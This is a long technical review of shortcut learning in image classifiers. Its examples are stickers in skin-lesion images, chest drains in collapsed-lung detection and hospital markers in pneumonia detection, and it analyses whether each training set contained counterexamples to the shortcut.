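# Documented shortcuts in image classifiers, and whether their training data contained counterexamples

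## What counts as a counterexample to a shortcut

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "cow", "camel", "benign" or "malignant". It learns its decision rule from a training set, a collection of pictures whose labels the developers know. A learning algorithm adjusts a neural network until its labels match the known ones on as many of these pictures as possible. The training error is the share of training pictures that the network still mislabels.

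Many different rules can fit the same pictures. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can do well on them by detecting grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that seems to recognise cows perfectly well but fails on a cow standing on a beach. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue, a visible feature that goes with the label in the training data but is not part of what the classifier should recognise. Grass is a cue for cows, and in X-rays a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, is a cue for collapsed lungs.

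Testing on new pictures does not necessarily expose a shortcut. Developers usually split one collection at random into a training set and a test set, so any pattern that runs through the training set also runs through the test set. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels each distinguished the stars from the moons. The network learned location, scored well on test pictures with the same layout, and fell to chance accuracy when the shapes were moved.

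A counterexample to a shortcut is a picture on which the shortcut and the intended rule disagree, such as a cow on a beach when the shortcut is to label grass as "cow." If the training set had no such pictures, training did not favor recognizing the cow over recognizing the grass. Someone could perhaps have noticed the shortcut if the set had hundreds of these pictures.

### The four-cell table

In an invented dataset of 1,000 skin lesion photographs, 500 lesions are benign and 500 are malignant. Some photographs show a sticker beside the lesion, and most of those lesions are benign. The shortcut is "sticker means benign, no sticker means malignant". Sorting the images by label and by whether they show a sticker gives four cells. The shortcut gives the right label for benign lesions with a sticker and malignant lesions without one, so the images in these two cells are aligned examples. It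 gives the wrong label for images in the other two cells, benign with no sticker and malignant with a sticker. These are the conflict cells, and their images are conflicting examples. The terms come from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020), which uses "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting". Many later papers call the conflict cells minority groups because they tend to be small.

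The table below shows three ways to fill the four cells and how many training errors each of four rules makes in each case. We assume that a careful look at the lesion always gives the right label.

| | Imperfect correlation | One-sided correlation | Complete correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, sticker (aligned) | 450 | 250 | 500 |
| Benign, no sticker (conflicting) | 50 | 250 | 0 |
| Malignant, sticker (conflicting) | 50 | 0 | 0 |
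| Malignant, no sticker (aligned) | 450 | 500 | 500 |
| Errors of "look at the lesion" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors of "sticker means benign, no sticker means malignant" | 100 | 250 | 0 |
| Errors of "sticker means benign, otherwise look at the lesion" | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors of "follow the sticker, but memorise the exceptions" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under imperfect correlation, both conflict cells contain images, and the plain sticker rule gets 100 images wrong. Training may not push the network towards the lesion, because the network can memorize the 100 exceptions instead. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) simulated the same proportion, 90% aligned and 10% conflicting. Each example consisted of a number for the real feature and a number for the cue, with the cue scaled up so that a model would learn it faster. In one variant, they added random numbers unique to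 each example. Without the random numbers, the model learned the cue first and then switched to the real feature, since nothing else could account for the exceptions. With them, it used the random numbers to fit the exceptions, reached zero training error, and still followed the cue on new examples.

Photographs are full of such individual detail, and real networks behave in much the same way. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a standard network on 4,795 pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, of which only 56 showed a waterbird on land. The network classified every training picture correctly, including those 56. Its accuracy on test pictures was 97.3% on average and 60.0% for the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background.

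One-sided correlation is easier to misread. When half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones have a sticker, the plain sticker rule gets 250 images wrong, but "if there is a sticker answer benign, otherwise look at the lesion" fits all 1,000. The benign images without stickers are not counterexamples to this second rule, because it classifies them correctly from the lesion. It fails only on a malignant lesion with a sticker, where it makes the dangerous mistake of labelling a cancer benign, and the training set has no such images. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes a real skin-image collection with this pattern, in which coloured patches appear in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. The number of conflicting images therefore does not settle much unless one also knows whether they are benign or malignant and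 whether they have a sticker.

A cell can also be empty by chance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calculates that if half of all images carry an irrelevant feature, the probability that *n* positive images either all have it or all lack it is 2^(1−*n*). That is 100% for one image and 1 in 512 for ten. With only ten malignant images and thousands of irrelevant features, some features will be present in all ten or absent from all ten. About half of the benign images will still carry each of these features, which is the one-sided pattern. The benign images can therefore refute the plain rule based on such a feature, but not the mixed rule.

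Under complete correlation, both conflict cells are empty and all four rules fit. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) define this as the case where a classifier using only the cue can reach zero loss (loss is the penalty for wrong or unsure answers that training tries to reduce). More data from the same source cannot help. In their example of cows on grass and camels on sand, the label of a single picture of a cow in the desert would be enough to choose between an animal classifier and a background classifier, but that picture has to come from another source. Lee and colleagues created complete correlation by deleting the minority groups from existing collections. In some tests, methods designed for milder correlations then did worse than random guessing on the worst group.

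The table can show that a shortcut was available, but a network may not use it. Nam and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour and digit went together in 99% of them. A network trained on these images to name the digit was right on only 50% of a balanced test set, compared with 96% after training on balanced data. A network trained to name the colour, with the digit as the misleading cue, was right on nearly 100%, even though the counts were the same. The cue did harm only when it was easier to learn than the intended feature, so showing that a classifier uses a shortcut requires evidence of its behaviour as well as a lopsided table.

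### Four questions about each case

"Were there counterexamples in the training data?" runs together several questions that can have different answers:

1. Were conflicting images in the training set, and in which cell?
2. Could anyone tell which images they were?
3. Would they have revealed the shortcut?
4. Did anyone use them?

Counterexamples in a training set can be hard to find because collections record the label and seldom the cue. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) notes that in many real settings nobody has labelled the groups or knows how they formed, and Nam and colleagues call labelling cues laborious and expensive because it requires workers who already understand the bias. If nobody recorded which photographs had stickers, only someone who already suspects stickers could pick out the 100 conflicting ones. Training loss can partly make up for the missing labels. Nam and colleagues found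 that when a network takes a shortcut, its loss on aligned images quickly falls to near zero, while its loss on conflicting images rises at first and falls only later. A developer who checks the high-loss images early in training therefore has a fair chance of finding the counterexamples.

Whether the images would have revealed a shortcut depends on when a developer checks and which images they check. Once the network has memorised the exceptions, it no longer makes errors on them in training. Bayat and colleagues conclude that one has to look at held-out images, which the network did not train on, and particularly at the minority ones. Having few conflicting images also makes a shortcut harder to detect. If 10 of 1,000 held-out images conflict and the classifier fails on all of them, its overall accuracy can still be 99%. If a developer tests those ten separately and the classifier gets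 six right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy on such images runs from about 26% to 88%. Under one-sided correlation, even a large conflict cell may be the wrong one to check.

Answering the last question requires a record of what the developers did. Such records are often missing, and a missing record does not establish that nobody looked.

### Tests, scores and what a test set can tell

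One of the three main ways people have found shortcuts is the error audit, in which a person looks through a model's mistakes for a shared pattern. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, point out that the auditor does not have to list possible problems in advance, but does have to recognise the pattern by eye and may miss a rare group.

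A subgroup test measures performance separately on images with and without the cue, or within each source of images. It requires labels for the cue. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) warn that small subgroups and many comparisons produce false alarms, and they treat a bad subgroup result as tentative until it is confirmed on a larger sample. A subgroup test also cannot measure performance on a combination of cue and class that is missing from the test set. In the one-sided sticker example, a test set from the same source contains no malignant lesions with stickers.

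An insertion test can supply counterexamples. The tester adds the suspected cue to an image, or removes it, and records how the prediction changes. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020) describes such a test on skin images, where the suspected cues were black frames and ruler marks. The experimenters inserted the marks because removing real ones is very complicated. For comparison, they also inserted red circles, which do not naturally occur in the collections they used. A large change in the prediction is direct evidence that the classifier responds to the cue. However, the test does not show how many training images were counterexamples, and an artificial mark may not look quite like a real one.

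Much of the medical evidence is reported as an AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) describes it as the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Because the AUC averages over pairs, good performance on a large group can hide poor performance on a small one. Suppose 90% of the malignant lesions in a test set have no sticker, and the classifier ranks them above benign lesions 98% of the time. The other 10% have stickers, and the classifier ranks them above benign lesions only 50% of the time. The overall AUC is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.50, or about 0.93, which looks good even though the classifier does no better than chance on one in ten malignant lesions.

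A classifier's score depends partly on how many of the positive images in the test set contain the shortcut. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, tested the same classifiers for collapsed lung on three sets of X-rays. The AUC was 0.85 when every collapsed lung in the set had a drain, 0.81 when half had one, and 0.77 when none did.

The researchers chose those proportions themselves, which is one reason counts from a test set are only indirect evidence about the training set. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) notes that the training and test sets of bird pictures also differ in how rare the uncommon pairings are. When developers split one collection at random, the proportions in the two sets are roughly the same, but a pairing missing from the test set may still appear in training. If a random sample of 300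 malignant images includes no stickers, up to about 1% of all malignant images could still have one (at 95% confidence). In a training set with 10,000 malignant images, that would be up to about 100 conflicting examples.

### Research models, products and systems in use

Most of the famous shortcuts come from research models, which a team trains, tests and describes in a paper, and no patient's care depends on their output. A product on sale comes from a company and, in medicine, usually has a regulator's permission, but it may still have few users. A system is in clinical use only when hospitals run it on their patients.

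Writing about shortcuts easily blurs the difference between failures in research models and failures in deployed systems. *Toward universal representations of the living*, for instance, lists pneumonia classifiers from a research study of chest X-rays alongside a sepsis predictor that hospitals had widely adopted, both as documented failures of clinical algorithms. Both failures are real, but only the sepsis predictor could have affected care.

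Whether a system is a research model or a product also affects what outsiders can find out about its training data. Research models often train on public collections, so anyone with enough time can look through the images and count the counterexamples. Liu and colleagues note that a product's training data is difficult to access because it is large and commercially valuable. They think an audit loses little without it, because a network can have almost no training error and still perform badly in use. They would accept a datasheet instead, which is a written description of how the developer collected and labelled the data. That seems right for a hospital that wants to know whether a product fails, but a datasheet is less useful for working out whether the developer's data contained counterexamples.

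US regulators ask for some subgroup tests. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, submissions report performance by characteristics such as age, sex, race, imaging device, and lesion size or shape. These analyses generally depend on someone knowing beforehand which subgroups matter, and the paper's examples do not include images with a sticker beside the lesion.

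## Chest drains in collapsed-lung detection: counts made by labelling images

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air collects between the lung and the chest wall. It can be fatal, and doctors usually find it on a chest X-ray. They may then watch the patient, operate, or insert a chest drain, a flexible plastic tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) warn in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* that the tube can be prominent on the X-ray, so a network might learn to detect the tube instead of the pneumothorax.

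A drain on an X-ray means that a doctor already knows about the pneumothorax or another problem in the pleural space, so a classifier is more useful for patients without one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe untreated pneumothoraces as life-threatening and treated ones as usually benign. Some patients without a drain are under observation and in no great danger, but others are waiting for someone to read their X-ray. At a Munich hospital, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (*Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, 2021) measured an average delay of an hour and a half between an X-ray that showed a pneumothorax and the radiologist's report.

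Radiologists also miss some cases. Graf and colleagues ran a pneumothorax detector over 20,000 X-ray studies and picked out those where the detector found a pneumothorax, the image showed no drain and the report mentioned no pneumothorax. A radiologist confirmed nine of the 62 candidates. A classifier that relied on drains would do worse on patients like these nine than on patients who had already been treated with a drain.

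### How an error audit found the shortcut

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health with 112,120 frontal chest X-rays of 30,805 patients. A program had used the radiologists' reports to label the images for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax (collapsed lung), but not for drains. John Zech had trained the network to reproduce CheXNet, a well-known classifier for the same collection. Both were research models and not in clinical use.

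A board-certified radiologist reviewed the network's false alarms and misses, and found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no chest drain. Luke Oakden-Rayner, also a radiologist, then labelled each pneumothorax image in the test set by whether it showed a drain, and 80% did. The network's AUC was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without.

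The team also reported that the network's positive calls were right 90% of the time for the group with drains and 60% of the time for the group without. That comparison exaggerates the problem because there were four times as many cases with drains. If both groups shared the same negatives, this difference alone would lower the 90% to about 69%, even if the network detected both groups equally well. AUC does not depend on the size of the groups, so its drop from 0.94 to 0.77 is better evidence.

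Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then tested whether k-means clustering could reveal the same pattern without drain labels. This method sorts images into a chosen number of groups by how similar the network's representations of them are. They sorted the pneumothorax test images into between two and five groups and compared groups with high and low error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group, so someone looking through both groups would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. But the method is not reliable in general. In a collection of bone X-rays, metal hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error group and 26% of the low-error group, even though the network performed quite differently on images with hardware.

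### How many training images had no drain

The shortcut is to predict pneumothorax when an image shows a chest drain and no pneumothorax when it doesn't. The counterexamples are images with pneumothorax but no drain (undrained positives) and images with a drain but no pneumothorax (drained negatives).

ChestX-ray14 has 5,302 images labelled as pneumothorax. If 20% of them had no drain, as in the radiologist's test set, that would be about 1,060 images. Later labels suggest that this estimate is too low.

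In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) labelled drains in the positives that the radiologist had not covered. Two of them, data science students with no medical background, studied radiology tutorials, then went through 3,709 images independently. The team kept the 3,543 images where both students were certain. In *NEATX*, Eriksen and Damgaard released each student's labels and the combined labels.

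Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) reused these labels in *Slicing Through Bias*, a study of automatic ways to find groups of images on which a classifier does badly. They report drains in 49.5% of the positive images from men and 42.8% of those from women. So between about 1,790 and 2,030 of the 3,543 images have no drain, depending on the mix of men and women. If the radiologist's 20% applies to the 1,592 images he labelled, about 320 more have no drain.

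Only some of these images were available for training. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, used the collection's official split, which puts 2,637 positives in the training and validation part and 2,665 in the test part. They count 973 test positives without a drain. Even if the students had labelled all 973, at least 800 or so of their undrained positives would be in the training and validation part. Zech may have split the images differently, but any split that kept most of the collection for training would have included many hundreds of undrained positives in the training data.

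A smaller count, from the SIIM-ACR dataset, is more trustworthy in one respect, because someone has outlined the pneumothorax on every positive image. The dataset was made for a 2019 competition using images from ChestX-ray14. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, count 2,379 positive images in it, 626 of them without a drain.

So the collection contained counterexamples, probably in the high hundreds at least, but nothing in it marked them. Graf and colleagues list CheXNet among the earlier work that did not consider the effect of drains.

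A developer who suspected drains could have checked by labelling only a sample of the images. If drains were as common as the radiologist found, 200 positives from the test set would include about 40 without one. An AUC of 0.77 measured on 40 positives is uncertain by about 0.09 either way, which is small enough to distinguish it from 0.94.

### A replication on images from another hospital

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the subgroup test on CheXpert, a collection of about 224,000 chest X-rays from Stanford. Two data science students labelled frontal images until they had found 300 pneumothorax images with drains. The team trained networks on 4,000 to 24,000 images, half of them with pneumothorax, and drew each training set three times to see how much the results varied.

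The networks did better on cases with drains than on cases without at every size of training set. Those trained on 4,000 images had an average AUC of 0.80 with drains and 0.70 without. For those trained on 24,000, the figures were 0.85 and 0.77, a slightly smaller gap. The team also tested the networks on ChestX-ray14 images, using the radiologist's drain labels. On these images, the networks trained on 24,000 scored 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without, and the gap did not shrink steadily as the training sets grew.

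The networks did worse on collapsed lungs without drains, even though their training sets probably contained thousands of these counterexamples. In a sample of 972 CheXpert images with drain labels, Olesen and colleagues found drains in about half of the images labelled positive for collapsed lung. If that share holds across the collection, the largest training set had nearly 5,000 positive images without drains.

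However, the test covered only three of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. Each test set combined 300 positives with 300 negatives, and none of the negatives had a drain, so the test could not measure how often a drain would cause a false positive. Oakden-Rayner's labels have the same limitation, because they cover only the pneumothorax images. The test did show that the networks had learned to detect more than drains. A classifier that detected only drains would have scored 1.0 on the set where every positive had one and 0.5 on the set where none did, whereas the networks scored 0.85 and 0.77.

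### Images with a drain but no pneumothorax

Images that show a drain but no collapsed lung (pneumothorax) are not rare in hospitals, because a drain can stay in place after the lung has re-expanded and doctors also use drains to remove fluid. An anecdote in *Generalization of Artificial Intelligence Models in Medical Imaging* (2022), a review of individual cases, is an early sign that these images cause trouble for classifiers. In an unpublished experiment, a pneumothorax classifier raised some false alarms. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influence the prediction, highlighted the tips of thin curled drains.

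Rueckel and colleagues collected X-rays of patients lying on their backs, checked each one by eye for pneumothorax, and recorded whether it showed a drain. Their test set has 581 positives with a drain and 179 without, and 293 negatives with a drain and 2,009 without. They used it to test CheXNet and three prototypes built with researchers from the medical equipment maker Siemens Healthineers.

One prototype, Algorithm 1, was trained on ChestX-ray14, with the pneumothorax outlined in 47% of the positives. It distinguished drained positives from undrained negatives with an AUC of 0.86, but in that comparison the presence or absence of a drain always indicates the right answer. It could not distinguish undrained positives from drained negatives, all of which are counterexamples, even when the pneumothorax was large.

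Some of those negatives may have been mislabelled. Rueckel and colleagues point out that a patient with a drain can have a little air left that nobody can see on the X-ray. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the algorithm would have to score air that radiologists can't see higher than a gap of over two centimetres in another patient.

Two later studies of CheXpert also found evidence that classifiers use chest drains to detect pneumothorax. Olesen and colleagues found that their networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with a drain, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, report an AUC of 0.995 on aligned images and 0.226 on conflicting ones, but they had deliberately chosen training images in which drains and pneumothorax occurred together.

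The table shows how large the two conflict cells are in each collection.

| Images | Positives without a drain | Negatives with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 test set, radiologist's labels (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues) | 20% | no labels |
| ChestX-ray14, students' labels (Cheplygina and colleagues; shares from Olesen and colleagues) | 51% of men's images, 57% of women's | no labels |
| SIIM-ACR, taken from ChestX-ray14 (Li and colleagues) | 626 of 2,379 (26%) | 266 of 2,379 (11%) |
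| CheXpert sample (Olesen and colleagues) | about 50% | 23% of men's images, 15% of women's |
| Munich, patients lying down (Rueckel and colleagues) | 179 of 760 (24%) | 293 of 2,302 (13%) |

Neither conflict cell is empty wherever someone has labelled both, so the correlation between drains and pneumothorax is imperfect and not one-sided or complete.

The 11% in the SIIM-ACR row allows a rough check on Zech's network. Suppose a classifier detected drains perfectly but used no other information, and 11% of the negatives had a drain. Positives with a drain would rank above the 89% of negatives without one and tie with the rest, for an AUC of 0.94. Positives without a drain would tie with the 89% and rank below the rest, for an AUC of 0.44. Zech's network scored 0.94 on positives with drains and 0.77 on those without. It did no better than a drain detector on the first group but much better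 on the second, so it must have learned something else too, presumably about the pneumothorax itself.

### Whether undrained cases are just harder

A lower score on undrained positives does not by itself prove that a network relies on drains. Doctors might leave small pneumothoraces undrained, and small ones are harder to see. Some undrained "positives" might also be labelling errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues gave three reasons to expect better performance on cases with drains. One is the shortcut: a drain is easy to recognise. The other two are that these cases were more numerous and had more reliable labels.

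Pneumothorax size does not explain the gap in Munich. Among patients with a pneumothorax on one side, the distance between lung and chest wall was under one centimetre in 41% of undrained cases and 40% of drained ones, and over two centimetres in 32% of undrained cases and 28% of drained ones. For SIIM-ACR, Li and colleagues divided the positives into four equal groups by pneumothorax volume and found that drains were slightly more common in the smallest group (77%) than in the largest (71%). If anything, the undrained pneumothoraces in these two collections are slightly larger.

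Li and colleagues also compared small cases with small cases. They tested eight foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images so that others can adapt them to particular tasks. Six had trained on medical images and two on general ones. The team first left each model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output. In the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces, the classifier built on one medical model, MedImageInsight, found 97% of those with a drain and 50% of those without. The other models also did far worse without a drain. Letting the whole model adapt to the task raised MedImageInsight's figure for undrained cases to 72%, still well below its 96% for drained ones. (The main text calls these figures sensitivity, the share of cases found, while a supplementary table labels the same numbers as AUC. Sensitivity makes more sense for groups that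 contain only positives.)

The same models also outlined the pneumothorax, a task in which a drain is little help. They were scored by the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 (no overlap with the true outline) to 1 (a perfect match). Performance on small cases was poor, but after adaptation all eight models did slightly better on the images without a drain. A ninth network, which the team trained from scratch, also did better on those images, scoring 0.31 without a drain and 0.25 with one. These results are strong evidence against the undrained cases being harder to see.

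Graf and colleagues compared different networks on the same test images, using labels that radiologists had settled by discussion or review. The test set contained 156 images of collapsed lungs with a drain and 39 without. CheXNet scored 0.91 with drains and 0.82 without. One of the team's own networks, which was given images cropped to the lungs, scored 0.94 on both. With so few undrained cases, CheXNet's 0.82 is uncertain by about 0.08 either way. Still, if those 39 images had been especially difficult or wrongly labelled, the second network should have scored lower on them too.

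In Munich, the prototype called Algorithm 2 had a higher AUC than Algorithm 1, at 0.83 versus 0.60 for undrained positives and 0.89 versus 0.77 for drained ones. Every positive image in Algorithm 2's training data had the pneumothorax outlined, and Rueckel and colleagues credit the outlines for the improvement. But Algorithm 2 was also trained on images from more hospitals, including a few images from the test hospital, so their experiment cannot separate the two possible causes. Whatever the cause, the undrained images contained enough information for a classifier to do better than Algorithm 1.

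Rueckel and colleagues found that AUC generally fell when they replaced undrained negatives with drained ones and kept the positives the same. The exception was the smallest pneumothoraces, which Algorithm 1 detected so badly that the team put the difference down to chance. Difficult or mislabelled positives can lower a network's score on undrained cases, but they cannot explain a fall that came from changing only the negatives.

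Mislabelling may still account for part of the original result. Label errors alone would lower the AUC from 0.94 to 0.77 only if almost 40% of the positives without a drain were false and none of those with a drain were. That error rate is high, but a program took the labels from written reports, and Cheplygina and colleagues found at best moderate agreement between ChestX-ray14's labels and three sets of labels from experts who had looked at the images. The true gap for Zech's network could therefore be smaller than 0.17. In Munich and in Graf and colleagues' test set, where people checked the images themselves, CheXNet still did worse on the cases without a drain.

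### Models trained on images and reports

Many newer X-ray models learn by matching images with text, often radiologists' reports. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six of these models on ChestX-ray14 without further training. The models classified each image by whether it better matched a phrase naming the disease or the phrase "Chest No Findings". The team compared results on a test group in which every positive case had a drain with results on one in which no positive case did.

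Five of the six models did better on images with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a score that emphasises finding rare positives, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, showed no gap, but it had done no better than guessing at pneumothorax in another test by the same team. A model that can't detect pneumothorax has no performance for a shortcut to inflate, so the lack of a gap is not reassuring.

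Pedersen and colleagues looked more closely at one of the five, MedCLIP. They kept its image network fixed and used ChestX-ray14 to train a simple classifier on the output of each of 17 successive stages. The classifier for the last stage had an AUC of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without, a much smaller gap than in Zech's network.

The two gaps probably measure different things. Pedersen and colleagues sorted the negatives as well as the positives by whether they had a drain, so their 0.840 appears to compare drained positives with drained negatives. Because every image in that comparison has a drain, a classifier could add a large bonus to the score of every drained image and still rank the images within each group equally well. A small gap of this kind means that the classifier can recognise pneumothorax about equally well with and without a drain in view, but not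 that it would ignore a drain when comparing a patient who has one with a patient who does not.

They also measured how far the predictions were from 0.5 at each stage. In the later stages, predictions for negatives with a drain were further from 0.5 than those for negatives without one. They interpreted this as a sign of the shortcut, but it is weak evidence because a prediction can also move away from 0.5 when the model becomes more confident in the correct answer.

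### How far the drain labels can be trusted

The radiologist found drains in 80% of the positives he labelled, and the students found them in between 43% and 50% of theirs, although all the images came from ChestX-ray14. Olesen and colleagues cite this difference as a reason for caution. The 166 images that the students left out cannot explain it, because even if every one had a drain, the students' share would rise to 52% at most.

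One possibility is that the two sets of images show different patients. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues describe the radiologist's images as coming from the original test set. In the official split, pneumothorax appears in 10% of test images but only 3% of training images, so the test set may contain more patients already under treatment.

The students may also have missed some drains. Cheplygina and colleagues trained a drain detector on the students' labels, and it reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93 on the radiologist's labels. AUC measures how well the detector ranks images, so it could be this high even if the students had been too reluctant to call something a drain.

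A third explanation is that many of the positives without drains do not show a pneumothorax. Drains appear in 74% of the SIIM-ACR positives, where each pneumothorax is outlined, and in 80% of the positives in Graf and colleagues' test set, where radiologists reviewed the labels. Both figures are close to the radiologist's 80% and far from the students' share. If this explanation is right, the higher counts of positives without drains include many mislabelled negatives, which are not counterexamples because they contain no untreated pneumothorax for the network to learn from.

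The original AUCs do not fit an 80% share very well, however. If all three used the same negatives and 80% of the cases had drains, the AUCs of 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without should average to 0.91 overall, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report 0.87. A share of about 59% would give 0.87. Pedersen and colleagues' counts for the official test set give a share of 63%.

ChestX-ray14 therefore contains between 626 and roughly 2,350 images with a genuine pneumothorax and no drain. The lower figure counts only those with an outline, and the upper is the most that would be consistent with the students' and the radiologist's labels. Even 626 is enough for a subgroup test. Narrowing the range would require labelling both the pneumothorax and the drain on the same images, since the students checked only for drains.

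Hand labelling also captures only the cues that someone thought to look for. Patients with drains tend to be sicker and may have other tubes and wires in view, and Rueckel and colleagues warn that other catheters could mislead a network in the same way. Some of the difference between drained and undrained cases could therefore come from unlabelled cues. Adding a drain to an X-ray or erasing one would separate the drain's effect from theirs, but none of these studies did this.

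The number of drained negatives in ChestX-ray14 is the least certain part of the count. None of these studies labelled drains by hand in all the negatives, so Sourget and colleagues trained a network on the students' labels and used it to label them. Pedersen and colleagues used the same machine labels and picked out five strange images while checking their data by hand. Three of the five had a small drain that was missing from the labels. Five hand-picked images do not give an error rate, but the total also looks too high. The machine labels put a drain in 10,494 of the 22,931 negatives in the test part, or 46%, compared with 11% in SIIM-ACR and 13% in Munich, so many of those drains are probably not there.

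## Hospital markers in pneumonia detection: exact counts from hospital records

X-rays are much easier to count by hospital than by whether they show a drain, because whoever assembles the images knows where each one came from, while finding drains requires someone to look at every image. The best-known case concerns pneumonia, a lung infection that can show up on a chest X-ray as patchy white areas. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled X-rays from two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates and published enough counts to fill in the whole four-cell table.

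The study used 112,120 frontal X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center (the ChestX-ray14 collection), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The researchers trained three networks based on CheXNet's design, one on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. These were research models for a simulated screening task, and no hospital used them on patients.

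### Why removing the metal markers would not have been enough

Radiology technicians place a small metal letter on the patient to mark the left or right side. The letters look different at different hospitals and usually appear in a corner of the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital system an image came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Heatmaps showed that the corners, and the metal letters in particular, strongly influenced its predictions.

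The network could still have identified the hospital with the letters erased. Its last layer divides an image into 49 regions, and the team calculated a separate hospital prediction from each. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 regions per image predicted NIH with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such regions. These counts somewhat overstate how widely the evidence is spread, because each region's prediction also draws on neighbouring parts of the image.

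Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to tell which of four public collections an X-ray came from: ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital or PadChest from a Spanish one. They took 100,000 images from each and converted them all to the same size and file format. Their best network was right about 99% of the time on images cropped to the lungs with the top corners blacked out. It did just as well when the images showed only the heart, the lungs and the large vessels between them.

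The network correctly identified the collection 89% of the time even when it was given only outlines of the organs. An outline contains no metal letter or scanner noise, so the collections probably differ in their patients or in how technicians positioned patients. Alternatively, the software that drew the outlines may have made different errors on each collection.

### The four-cell table

The shortcut in its plainest form is "Mount Sinai means pneumonia, NIH means no pneumonia".

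| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 14,515 (aligned) | 27,881 (conflicting) |
| NIH | 1,353 (conflicting) | 110,767 (aligned) |

Across the whole collection, 29,234 of the 154,516 images (19%) conflict with the rule. About 70% of the patients went into training, so the pooled network trained on roughly 20,500 conflicting images, including about 950 NIH images with pneumonia. Both groups of conflicting images are large, and a developer could have listed them in minutes.

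The conflicting images are enough to show that the plain rule is wrong. It makes more errors than answering "no pneumonia" every time, which would be wrong on 15,868 images. But a network can also start from the pneumonia rate at each hospital and adjust for what the lungs look like. The odds of pneumonia at Mount Sinai are about 43 times the odds at NIH. Suppose that, at both hospitals, a certain shadow is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. An image with that shadow has an 11% chance of a pneumonia label if it comes from NIH and an 84% chance if it comes from Mount Sinai.

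Those probabilities are correct for the pooled data, so a network that ignored the hospital would have a higher training loss. A chest X-ray often isn't enough to determine whether a patient has pneumonia, whereas the lesion in the sticker example was always enough to determine the label. The hospital therefore remains useful however well the network reads the lungs. Adding more conflicting images of the same kind would not change this, as long as the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals stayed different.

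### Comparing patients within one hospital

The conflicting images can still expose the shortcut without outside data. Within one hospital, every image has the same origin, so knowing the origin cannot help rank them. Zech and colleagues measured the AUCs in the table, except for the two values of 0.5, which follow from the definition of AUC.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
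|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Nothing but each hospital's pneumonia rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | not tested |

The bottom row describes a trivial model that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Its AUC of 0.861, which would look respectable for a pneumonia detector, is probably the most useful number in the paper. The team added this model after outside reviewers had seen the analysis.

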